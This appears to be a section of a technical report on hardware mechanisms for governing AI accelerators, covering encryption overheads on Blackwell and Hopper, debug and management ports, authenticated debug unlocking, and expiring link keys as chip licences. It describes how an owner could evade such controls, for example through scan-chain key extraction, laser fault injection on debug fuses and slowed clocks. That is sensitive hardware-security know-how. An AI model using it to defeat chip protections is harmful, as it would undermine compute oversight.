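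Blackwell's NVLink has its own encryption circuits. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they run at or near the link's full speed, although NVIDIA's software did not support the feature at first. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVLink encryption for up to eight accelerators in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's 2026 post on Blackwell's performance, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, gives the same limit. That is enough for an ordinary eight-accelerator server but only a ninth of the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack.

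NVIDIA announced encryption for the whole rack with Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes every bus as encrypted, across the CPUs, the accelerators and the entire NVLink domain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a "unified security domain" of 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the interconnects between them.

### Where NVIDIA's encryption ends

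NVIDIA's public descriptions do not establish whether its switches decrypt NVLink traffic, or which component creates and holds the keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur write only that the NVLink pathway is encrypted. They place the keys for the virtual machine's and accelerator's memory in slots that the hypervisor cannot reach, but do not mention NVLink keys among them. The descriptions of Vera Rubin fit both hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption, because both encrypt the traffic on every wire. Rubin's security domain includes the interconnects, which might mean that its switches are trusted or only that the traffic crossing them is protected.

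The best evidence on Blackwell comes from Verma and Drean, whose company, Tinfoil, runs AI models in confidential mode. They describe Blackwell's switches as outside the trust boundary and unable to work on readable data, which would make the encryption end to end. They also report that confidential mode disables multicast and SHARP on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid likewise found multicast through the switch blocked on their B200 server.

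The missing multicast is weak evidence, however, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes and an operations guide (NVIDIA, 2025) list multicast as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too. In that mode, NVLink traffic is unencrypted and the switches are trusted, so encryption cannot be the reason multicast is missing. Its absence on Hopper also conflicts with Verma and Drean's view that the loss of multicast helps explain why Blackwell slows down more than Hopper, unless a later driver restored multicast on Hopper.

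If Blackwell's encryption is end to end, the loss of simple copying might also point to pair keys, since sender keys would allow copying. But NVIDIA may have disabled copying and addition together because its software treats them as one feature. Where the keys are set matters more for a guard processor. If NVIDIA's driver sets them, the owner's software could probably read or replace them. If the accelerators agree on them privately, a guard processor would need a new way to supply its own keys.

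### What encryption costs

The slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured on a server with two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight B200 accelerators, 1 to 3% for well-configured inference (running a finished model) and 10 to 13% for training, cover the entire confidential mode. To isolate NVLink, they also measured transfers among four of the accelerators:

| NVLink test | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
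| Large transfers by copy engines | 11 to 12% less bandwidth |
| Large transfers by the arithmetic blocks | 18% less bandwidth |
| Group exchanges, such as all-reduce | 10% less bandwidth |
| Small writes to a peer | 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 |

The entry for group exchanges may be too low, because the printed speeds fall by 16% in one test (from 185 to 156 GB/s) and by 13% in the other (from 149 to 130 GB/s).

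How much this slows a model depends on how often its accelerators communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that one model lost about 3% of its speed when split across eight accelerators and 1.5% when split across four. The length of the answers mattered even more. The model was 14% slower with answers of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 1% slower with answers of 2,048. The encrypted exchanges that add the most delay happen while the model reads the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more output.

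Encrypting the PCIe link to the host adds its own overhead. NVIDIA currently encrypts that traffic in software on about one CPU core per accelerator, which limits it to roughly 10 GB/s. Verma and Drean measured a drop in throughput from 56 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. Each command to the accelerator also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, which sent about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands and replayed them as a single command, the slowdown was only 4%. This is one reason well-configured software performs so much better. Neither benchmark tested inline encryption with PCIe IDE.

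### A second benchmark

Verma and Drean both published their results in June 2026. They used eight B300s, a later Blackwell accelerator, and eight H200s from the Hopper generation, also with Intel's protected virtual machines. The slowdown in inference ranged from about 1% on software adapted to confidential mode to more than double the delay between tokens on unadapted software handling one request at a time. NVIDIA's own test on B300s found a loss of 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on load and prompt length, which is near the low end of that range.

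Verma and Drean found that training throughput fell by 18 to 32%. The table converts these losses into extra time. For example, a run at 82% of its normal speed takes 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as long. Full training here updates all of a model's weights, while LoRA updates only a small added set.

| Benchmark | Training run | Accelerators | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 13% |
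| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full | 8 B300 | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full | 8 H200 | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 48% |

The models and training software differ, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Verma and Drean also ran each training test only once in each mode. They attribute LoRA's higher overhead to its lighter steps, which do less arithmetic, so the fixed overhead makes up a larger share of each step. Asad and Grunseid similarly explain their 8-bit result by saying that the step is shorter, so communication takes up more of it. That explanation fits poorly, because without encryption their 8-bit step took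 longer (14.5 seconds) than their 16-bit step (13.95 seconds).

The two benchmarks disagree more clearly about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the extra training time to encrypted communication between accelerators. But Verma and Drean's H200s still slowed down by at least 22%, even though Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted. Small exchanges between accelerators took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Verma and Drean conclude that most of this delay comes from work the accelerator's secure firmware does before each exchange. The 11 microseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured for small writes are in the same range.

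Verma and Drean's Hopper results serve as a control, and they make it likely that the encryption circuits cause only part of the slowdown. For large transfers, Hopper kept 94% of its normal bandwidth and Blackwell 89%, so encryption may account for about five percentage points of the loss. A design that encrypted NVLink without the rest of confidential mode might therefore be faster than these tests suggest, but it would still lose SHARP if the encryption were end to end.

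Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that AI developers might accept a cost increase from flexHEG of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level support. Well-configured inference would mostly meet the 5% limit. Training would need high-level support even on Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit figures, and all of Verma and Drean's training results exceed 20%. None of these tests included a guard processor or more than eight accelerators, so the cost for a full rack is unknown.

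### Knowing which accelerators work together

Several proposed rules depend on knowing which accelerators are combining their work. A guard processor could learn this from the keys it issues, but what it can learn from them differs between hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption. No published source compares the two schemes for this purpose, so what follows is an inference.

With hop-by-hop encryption, a key shared by accelerator A and a switch shows only that A is connected to that switch. The switch's routing determines whether A's data go to B, which has approval, or to D, which does not. In NVIDIA's racks, the Fabric Manager software configures the routes and can divide the accelerators into partitions. If the owner runs that software, the guard processor cannot rely on it. The switch would have to accept only routes that a guard processor had approved, and prove through attestation that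 it was using them.

A governed switch could be a good place for enforcement because it could record how much data each accelerator sends to each peer, and a rack of 72 accelerators might have only 18 switch chips to secure. But the switches in a Blackwell rack would have to decrypt everything they received and encrypt everything they sent, about 130 TB/s in total. At Petrie and Aarne's 75 operations per byte, that is about 10¹⁶ operations a second, or the arithmetic capacity of five H100s. An owner who compromised one switch could also read the traffic of every accelerator connected to it.

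SHARP would interfere with flexHEG's receipts for computation. Suppose accelerator A sends a result with a signed receipt for 100 operations, and accelerator B sends one with a receipt for 200. The switch adds the two results, so neither accelerator's signature covers the sum. The switch would have to check both receipts, add the counts and sign a new receipt for 300. Because this is part of a guard processor's work, the switch would need the same scrutiny as a guard processor.

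With end-to-end encryption, the guard processors control which accelerators can communicate by choosing which keys to give them. If they give A's sender key only to B and C, D cannot read A's data, even if the owner changes the switches' routing or replaces them with unapproved ones. The guard processors would have a record of which accelerators could communicate, but not of which ones did, or how much. They could estimate actual communication more closely by issuing keys for one job at a time or by having accelerators report their packet counts, though the second method requires trusting the accelerators' reports.

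An approved switch could perhaps still do the addition if it were treated as another member of the cluster. It would receive the 72 sender keys, decrypt and add the results, and encrypt the sum with a 73rd key of its own. Only clusters that needed SHARP would have to trust a switch, while the others could use end-to-end encryption alone.

End-to-end encryption seems the better starting point for a rule about which accelerators may work together, because the switches don't have to be trusted. Verma and Drean's account suggests that Blackwell may already work this way for groups of up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA would still have to let a guard processor choose the keys, and show that no switch or driver can obtain them.

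## Debug, test and management interfaces

An accelerator that encrypts all its PCIe and NVLink traffic can still be open to attack through its slower connections. Manufacturers include these for testing, monitoring and repair, and some of these connections give access to the accelerator's memory or control over its processors.

| Interface | What it is for | Why it is hard to remove |
|---|---|---|
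| Factory test port | Finding defects in each die and finished package | Faulty chips would reach customers |
| Debug port, usually JTAG | Stopping the chip's processors and reading their registers and memory | Engineers could not trace many hardware and firmware faults |
| Low-speed management bus, such as SMBus | Reporting temperature, power use and inventory | The server needs the readings to control cooling and detect failures |
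| Baseboard management controller | Remote updates, power control and logs | Large sites have too many servers for technicians to visit each one |
| Firmware storage | Holding start-up firmware and settings in a memory chip on the board | The accelerator cannot start without firmware, which also needs updates |
| PCIe control registers | Letting the driver identify and set up the accelerator | The driver needs some of them before the link has any keys |

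The test access that factories use to find defects can also expose keys. A scan chain connects a chip's storage elements in a line, so a tester can shift chosen values in and read the results out. If four elements hold the key bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, four clock ticks bring those bits to an output pin. *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (2024) reviews attacks that recovered AES and RSA keys through test access, and describes the available countermeasures as limited or costly.

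The chip itself has to block access, because leaving the connectors off the board would not help much. An owner who can rework a board can solder wires to the accelerator's contacts. The owner can also reach the firmware storage, although signature checks should stop the accelerator from running altered firmware.

The management controller gives the broadest access of these interfaces. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that technicians can use it to get full access to a server, including firmware updates and the accelerator's performance counters. Administrators can also change confidential mode through the management network.

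### The H100 register scan

The register scan by Gu and colleagues appears to be the only systematic survey that outsiders have published of any of these interfaces. It took 4,194,304 reads in each mode, with these results:

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

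With the mode off, about 333,000 locations returned a value, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA calls the circuit that blocks access to the others the BAR0 decoupler, after the PCIe name for the register window. It leaves some registers visible so that the host can still manage the accelerator, but no public document explains what all 1,042 do.

The scan is good evidence that the H100 can hide most of its registers from the host, but weaker evidence that the remaining ones are safe. A register that returned zero could be hidden, nonexistent, or visible and holding zero, so more than 1,042 registers may be readable. The researchers also tested only reads. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, which could matter much more than a read to an owner trying to start a program.

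The window gives access to at least one important setting. Asad and Grunseid changed the confidential-mode setting on their B200s by setting a bit through it. An accelerator in encrypted-only mode would have to ignore such a request, or accept it only from the guard processor. Some of the other visible registers are probably harmless, such as one identified by Gu and colleagues that only indicates when a new memory fault has occurred.

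The results come from one accelerator model running one firmware version, and they cover PCIe but not JTAG or the management bus. A designer would need NVIDIA's full list of exposed registers, including what a write to each one does, and would have to recheck it for every new generation.

### What a slow port can carry

In the earlier example, a 1 MB/s debugging port was too slow for training but fast enough to run a finished model. Suppose an owner has found a similar port and wants to load 100 GB of weights, which would fit on a single B200. The loading time in seconds is 8 × 10¹¹ bits divided by the port's speed in bits per second.

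| Speed | Comparable connection | Time to load 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | A fast management bus | About 9 days |
| 480 Mbit/s | USB 2.0 | 28 minutes |
| 64 GB/s | An H100's PCIe link, in one direction | Under 2 seconds |

Training across several accelerators would be impractically slow at the first two speeds. If eight accelerators each had 100 GB of corrections to combine after every step, the usual ring method would make each one send 175 GB. At 480 Mbit/s that takes 49 minutes, so communication alone would take more than nine years over 100,000 steps. Some training methods exchange results only once every few hundred steps, which would cut the communication time to days or weeks. But each accelerator would then have to hold the whole model and its training data structures, which take several times as much memory as the weights. A slow port might therefore be enough to train a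 small model on many accelerators.

Running a finished model needs much less bandwidth. At about four bytes of text per token, an output of 1,000 tokens a second takes 32 kbit/s, and even the 1 Mbit/s port could carry 30 times that. The nine-day load happens only once, as long as the accelerator keeps its power, and the owner can load thousands of accelerators in parallel through their separate ports.

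A model too large for one accelerator could also run this way if each accelerator held some of its layers. If each one passes 8,192 two-byte numbers (about 16 KB) per token to the next, a 480 Mbit/s port could carry about 3,700 tokens a second, and a 1 Mbit/s port about eight.

A port's speed matters only if the port gives the right kind of access. To run a model, the owner has to write to the accelerator's memory, start a program and read the result. A bus that only reports temperatures allows none of these.

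Keys are a more serious problem because a 256-bit session key takes only a quarter of a millisecond to cross a 1 Mbit/s port. A single changed bit might also turn off encrypted-only mode. The owner could then use the fast PCIe link for everything else. Slowing a port is therefore no defence if it can read keys or change security settings.

### Closing the ports

NVIDIA's confidential mode already restricts most of these interfaces. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it disables JTAG, blocks every management path that could reach a customer's data, and limits the other paths to anonymous information about the card's health. The host cannot reach the accelerator's protected memory over PCIe, but part of the memory is unprotected. In encrypted-only mode, the accelerator would have to block programs from running from that part.

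Some of this protection depends on firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of the GSP, the accelerator's management processor, as having full access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A management command that exploited a flaw in the GSP's firmware might therefore reach memory that cannot be accessed directly over the bus.

Two flaws from September 2025 show that firmware settings can also affect debug access. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, describes one in NVIDIA's Hopper servers, where misconfigured start-up firmware on the accelerator could let an attacker set an unsafe debug level. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the same problem in a component called LS10, apparently an NVLink switch chip. Both entries give denial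 of service as the possible result. Neither mentions access to memory or keys, and neither explains what else the unsafe level allowed, which would matter more to an owner.

A fuse can disable a debug port more firmly than a setting can. Texas Instruments' *Secure Debug User Guide* describes processors that accept signed requests to open debug access, but these requests have no effect if the chip's fuses have disabled JTAG.

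In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used laser-induced faults to reopen a permanently disabled debug port on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The chip stores eight copies of the fuse setting and disables debugging if at least three are set, but an ordinary register can override the setting, and the laser changed that register. Plin then recovered a 128-bit test secret, because the chip's recovery mode interrupted start-up before the firmware had locked the secret.

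The attack required possession of the chip, destructive preparation to expose its back, and a setup that cost about $250,000. Plin also found the right places to attack on the same chip before locking it, so the experiment did not establish how easily the attack would transfer to another chip. An accelerator is much larger and may have better defences, but one with a robust fuse and a fragile override would have the same design weakness. The fuse should control the port directly, or any override should have as much redundancy as the fuse.

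A guard processor could also filter management traffic, which is light enough for a small chip to inspect completely. Petrie and Aarne suggest the server's plug-in management module as one possible location for a guard processor, partly because operators can replace the module without changing the motherboard. They warn that the module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily falsify what a guard there measures. Such a guard could supplement one on PCIe but not replace it.

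### Counters and profilers

Confidential mode also switches off the accelerator's performance counters, because a hypervisor could use them to infer what a customer is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler could no longer trace programs on the accelerator and that fine-grained timers became unreliable. To time each command, they had to turn on a debug mode that slowed the accelerator. NVIDIA provides a separate development mode that keeps the encryption but allows counters, and the attestation report shows when this mode is on.

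A governance design has less reason to hide the performance counters. They show the owner data about its own workload, and knowing how busy the arithmetic circuits are does not help it run that workload without a guard processor. Petrie and Aarne list counters as a possible source of operation counts for checking compliance. An accelerator in encrypted-only mode could probably leave most counters on so that developers could still tune their software. It would have to exclude any counter or timer that revealed something about the circuits handling keys.

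### Debug unlocking

If a fuse permanently closes the debug port, the manufacturer may not be able to find out why an accelerator failed. Many chips therefore have an authenticated unlock, which opens the port only after the chip checks a signed request.

Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, has one of the best-documented schemes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a series of life-cycle states that the chip records in fuses, so it can move forward but never back. The main ones are:

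- **Raw.** The new chip allows no test access until the factory supplies a token.
- **Test unlocked.** The debug and factory test ports are open for finding defects.
- **Manufacturing.** The factory adds secrets and the public keys for later unlocking.
- **Production.** The ports are closed, but a signed request can open debug access at one of up to eight levels, each with its own privileges.
- **Repair.** The debug and test ports are fully open again, and the chip's service life is over.
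- **Scrap.** The chip erases the secrets in its fuses.

Two details would need attention in an accelerator. The token that opens a raw chip is built into the circuits, so it is the same for every chip of that design. Someone who stole new accelerators and knew the token could open their test ports, even though they had never been paired. The repair state relies on the chip being taken out of service. But an owner might want to keep using an accelerator with fully open ports, so the chip should erase its keys and permanently disable most of its arithmetic circuits before entering that state.

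An unlock request should work on only one chip. Texas Instruments puts the chip's identification number in the signed certificate, although a manufacturer can configure the chip to accept a wildcard that skips the check. NVD's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* describes a flaw in Caliptra that let an attacker with access to the signing service use a token issued for one device to unlock another with the same unlock key. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, rates it 1.8 out of 10. The flaw would be more serious in a governance scheme, because an owner could get permission to repair a broken accelerator and use that permission to unlock a working one.

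An accelerator should also cancel the permission at its next reset or after a fixed time, without the owner's help. NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* tells operators to remove a debug token after using it and then reset the storage of the CPU and the management controllers. An operator protecting its own servers has good reason to do this, but an owner trying to evade the rules would leave the token in place.

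### What restricted access costs in repairs

Much routine diagnosis does not require debug access. NVIDIA's diagnostic software works through the management controllers to collect system logs, records from the root-of-trust chips and register contents from a support chip on the accelerator board. If a technician can identify the faulty part from this data, they only need to replace it. Meta's Llama 3 run had about nine interruptions a day, so requiring outside approval for every diagnosis would quickly become a burden.

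Deeper analysis is harder to reconcile with security. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* recommends signed unlocking for failure analysis because it preserves the contents of the chip's memory, which may contain evidence of the fault. On an accelerator, those contents may also include session keys and model weights. Wiping only the keys before unlocking would be a reasonable compromise when the weights belong to the owner, but not when the rules require the weights to stay encrypted. In that case, some faults that occur only during a particular job would be very hard to trace.

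The accelerator should also block ordinary traffic on its PCIe and NVLink ports while debug access is open. Engineers could still send fixed test patterns over a link to look for a bad connection, but they could not reproduce a fault that depends on ordinary traffic.

Another option is to repair less. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in a sealed enclosure so that the system can tolerate a few failures. They expect this to be simpler in a rack like the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. The owner would pay for the spares, and the manufacturer would learn less about why its chips fail.

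### Who should hold the unlock keys

In Silicon Labs' scheme, the customer holds the unlock key and can delegate limited access to others. This suits a company protecting its products from outsiders, but if the accelerators used it, their owner could unlock them.

The manufacturer could hold the unlock key instead, since its engineers do most of the deep analysis. NVIDIA already has tools for debug tokens, such as *mlxtokengenerator*, which prepares them for signing and installation on network devices. But the unlock key would carry the same risks of theft and government pressure as the manufacturer's signing key. A stolen key might also be impossible to replace. Caliptra's fuse map has bits for revoking firmware-signing keys but lists none for the eight production unlock keys, and the factory locks those keys in place.

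The eight keys could have different holders, which suggests dividing access by how much harm it could do. The following division is an inference, not a published design:

| Access | Who approves it | What the accelerator does first |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures, error counts and logs | Nobody | Leaves out memory contents and keys |
| Debugging of selected processors | The manufacturer and one independent signer | Wipes its session keys and closes its links to ordinary work |
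| Full test access | The parties that control pairing, once the accelerator is at an approved facility | Erases its identity and pairing keys and ends its service life |

The independent signer in the second row would make it harder for the manufacturer to unlock accelerators secretly, and would have a record of how many accelerators each owner had asked to unlock. Full test access needs the strictest control because it could reveal almost anything on the chip. The owner would lose the accelerator, but an accelerator that needs this level of analysis has often failed already.

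## Link keys that expire

An accelerator could run indefinitely on one set of session keys, even with its debug ports closed and an approved guard processor attached. After approving a job, the guard processor could not control the link again until someone turned off the power. If the keys had a time limit, both ends of the link would erase them when they expired, and an accelerator in encrypted-only mode could then neither take work nor return results. The session key would act as a kind of licence, since the owner would need fresh approval to get new keys.

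Chip licences are an established proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, describes time-limited or usage-limited licences, issued by a national regulator or treaty body, as a "pause button" for AI development. Most such proposals put the licence check inside the accelerator. Using link keys for the same purpose is an inference from those proposals and from how encrypted links change their keys.

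### From approval to new keys

Suppose each approval lasts 90 days and the owner starts the renewal on day 76, to leave two weeks for delays. The cycle could work as follows:

1. **Request.** The guard processor generates a fresh random number. The owner sends it to the approving authority, along with the identification numbers of the guard processor and its accelerator.
2. **Approval.** The authority signs a short file with these three numbers, the length of the new period and the oldest firmware version that the guard processor may run.
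3. **Check.** The guard processor verifies the signature, the numbers and its own firmware version. If anything is wrong, the old deadline stands.
4. **Installation.** The guard processor and the accelerator agree on new session keys and load them beside the old ones.
5. **Changeover.** Each sender switches to the new keys. On a PCIe IDE link, according to SemiWiki, the K bit in a packet's prefix identifies which of the two key sets it belongs to, so traffic doesn't have to stop.
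6. **Erasure.** Once the last packets under the old keys have arrived, both ends erase those keys.

If no valid approval arrives by day 90, both ends of the link erase every key and close their ports. The erasure has to be complete because leftover packets can take effect in a new session, as in the IDE flaw CVE-2025-9614.

The placement of the guard processor determines what enforces the deadline. An inline guard can stop forwarding traffic. A guard that only issues keys can't do this, so the link circuits in the accelerators need their own timer or packet limit.

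### Why change keys at all?

The cryptographic reasons to replace a session key are to avoid repeating a nonce and to limit how much traffic one leaked key exposes. A separate policy reason is to make the owner ask for permission again.

Nonces would not force a renewal within the life of any accelerator. CHIPS Alliance's interface for loading IDE keys takes a 256-bit key and a 64-bit starting value, which matches the 64-bit packet count in the nonce. A 64-bit counter has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, values. If a link carried 900 GB/s, the speed of an H100's NVLink, in packets of 256 bytes, the counter would run out after

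2⁶⁴ × 256 / (900 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 166 years. At the H100's PCIe speed of 128 GB/s it would take nearly 1,200 years. NVIDIA has not published the width of NVLink's own counter, so the first figure only shows what IDE's counter could handle at that speed.

AES has a tighter limit. Under one key, different input blocks always produce different output blocks, whereas random blocks would occasionally repeat. After *q* blocks, an eavesdropper's advantage in telling AES output from random blocks is at most about *q*²/2¹²⁹. A link at 900 GB/s would have to change keys about every two hours to keep this advantage below one in four billion. This limit is cautious, and passing it would not reveal the key.

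The chips can change link keys within an approved session without contacting anyone. How often the owner must renew approval is therefore a policy choice, and a 90-day approval could cover more than 1,000 automatic key changes.

### Licences inside the accelerator

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes offline licensing, in which a regulator signs a small file that allows one accelerator to run for a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

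When the accelerator starts, its firmware looks for an unused licence. It checks that the device number matches its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

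The hard part is recording which licences the chip has used, because an owner who can restore an old copy of that record can reuse one licence forever. Blowing a fuse for each licence would prevent this, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses, a chip with a five-year life could accept a new licence only every 18 days. Petrie instead proposes that the chip generate a random request each time it starts, as in step 1 of the link-key cycle.

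A later design spreads the check across the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or routing data. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on and falls with every operation. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari notes that this design leaves the blocks exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

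FlexHEG puts the check in the guard processor instead. Petrie and Aarne propose a periodic licence that specifies a minimum firmware version, so an owner cannot keep old rules by refusing to update.

| Scheme | Where the check happens | What runs out | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Firmware on the accelerator | Clock cycles | All computation |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of circuits on the accelerator | Operations | The operations those circuits control |
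| FlexHEG licence | Guard processor | Time or clock cycles | Use of the accelerator through the guard processor |
| Expiring link keys | Guard processor or link circuits | Time or packets | Traffic on the links |

Link keys need the least new logic on an accelerator that already has encrypted-only mode, and they can stop some connections while leaving others open. For example, the authority could renew the PCIe keys but let the NVLink keys expire, and the accelerator would keep working alone. The embedded off-switches give the strongest control because they stop the arithmetic itself.

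### How long an approval should last

The usual flexHEG example is an expiry period of three months. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could then ignore a new rule for up to that long, but that very frequent renewals would burden operators. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with about one month, while engineers are still finding bugs in the firmware, and lengthening the period as the firmware stabilises. They would shorten it again if AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Each update would set its own lifetime.

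A long approval period also gives an owner more time to use a compromised guard processor. Suppose an owner breaks into a guard processor on day 10 of a 90-day approval and the authority finds out on day 15. The authority can refuse the next renewal, but the current approval still lasts another 75 days. With one-day approvals, the owner would have less than a day left.

This works only if something other than the compromised guard processor enforces the deadline. A guard processor that the owner controls could ignore its own clock and keep issuing keys. To prevent this, the accelerator could refuse new keys until it receives the signed approval, which would have to include a random number the accelerator generated. This is much the same check as in offline licensing. Alternatively, peers could reject guard processors that lack a current approval, but an accelerator could still work alone.

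### Clocks, counters and saved-up time

Enforcing a key's expiry requires a reliable clock. A real-time clock keeps running while the accelerator is off, so it needs a battery. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues expected the guard processor to have battery-powered tamper sensors anyway, and these could also protect the clock.

The owner could also try to slow the guard processor's clock. If the processor took its timing from a separate crystal on the board, swapping in a crystal that ran at half speed would stretch a 90-day approval to 180 days. To detect this, the processor could compare several clocks, including one on its own chip. Petrie suggests a similar comparison for usage meters, and adds that a mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance.

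Counting the accelerator's own cycles avoids this problem, because slowing the counter slows the work too. But it lets an owner save up running time. Suppose an owner receives enough cycles each quarter for 90 days of continuous use and uses the accelerators half the time. After a year, the owner would have about six months of running time left over. A state planning to leave a treaty could save up running time this way and use it after the other parties had stopped signing.

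There are partial remedies. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports, and Petrie proposes that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. The chip could also cap its allowance, so that a new approval replaces the old balance instead of adding to it. In the off-switch design, the allowance disappears whenever the power goes off, so the owner must keep the chips powered to maintain a reserve.

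The best choice for a guard processor may be a timer that starts when the processor generates its request. The processor would need to track only the time elapsed since then, not the date, and any loss of power would end the approval, so it would need no battery. However, after a power cut, a whole data centre would need new approvals before it could resume work.

### Work that is already loaded

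When the keys expire, the links close, but a program that is already running does not stop. Training across many accelerators would stall almost at once, but a single accelerator with a model and a batch of prompts in its memory could keep running. At 1,000 tokens a second and four bytes a token, it would produce about 350 MB of text a day, which it could store until its links reopened.

The accelerator could prevent this by wiping its memory when the keys expire. An honest owner whose renewal arrived late would then lose any unsaved work, so the guard processor should warn the owner early enough to save a copy of the model. Wiping would not help against an owner who has found another way to read results out, such as a slow port. The accelerator would need an internal check, like Petrie's security blocks, to stop the work itself.

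Nor does expiry undo anything the owner did while the keys were valid. Model weights that left the accelerator in readable form stay readable.

### The off-switch objection

If an accelerator needs continued approval from someone outside to work, that person can turn it off by withholding approval. This is deliberate. Petrie argues that the chip has to stop by default because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. This default also creates at least three dangers for owners who follow the rules.

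A network failure, a software fault at the authority or a missed deadline could stop thousands of accelerators whose operators had broken no rules. The outage would be larger if all the approvals expired on the same day.

A government that controlled renewals could coerce others by withholding them in an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous version, in which a state secretly bypasses the mechanism on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's, so that its rivals' accelerators lock while its own keep running.

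An attacker who stole the authority's approval keys could license any accelerator, and one who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable them all. Each extra backup protects against destruction but gives a thief another target.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise finds that chips with built-in compliance locks would help prevent violations but could be used against their users. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* calls a complete shutdown too drastic because not every threat requires one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. Expiring link keys partly avoid this problem because the authority can close only selected links.

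NVIDIA rejects the whole approach. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote the statement after a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the post also urged US policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling features in hardware.

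NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with a backdoor for decrypting users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The company accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone because they are optional and the user controls them.

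Expiring link keys resemble the parking brake more than they resemble Clipper. The guard processor and the accelerator would generate the session keys themselves, so the authority could refuse an approval but could not read the owner's traffic. However, even an owner who knows about the deadline would depend on someone else's signature, and a single authority would be the kind of single point of failure that NVIDIA warns about.

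### Offline delivery

An approval is a small signed file, so it can reach the guard processor by any route. Petrie suggests that the owner of accelerators with no internet connection could collect the accelerators' device numbers and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. In an emergency, approvals could travel by satellite or on a storage device. At 1 KB each, approvals for 100,000 accelerators would total 100 MB. Petrie and Aarne also mention data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so a secure site could receive approvals without giving data a way out.

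The off-switch design would have to deliver far more licences. Petrie assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. With one guard processor per accelerator, the same schedule would require two million a day.

Offline delivery, early renewal and staggered deadlines deal fairly well with network failures. They offer no protection against an authority that refuses to sign.

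### Approval by several parties

Dividing signing authority among several parties helps protect against both theft and coercion. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign any change to the rules, but letting a majority extend the current rules when members disagree. A single state could then block a new restriction without being able to shut down everyone's accelerators.

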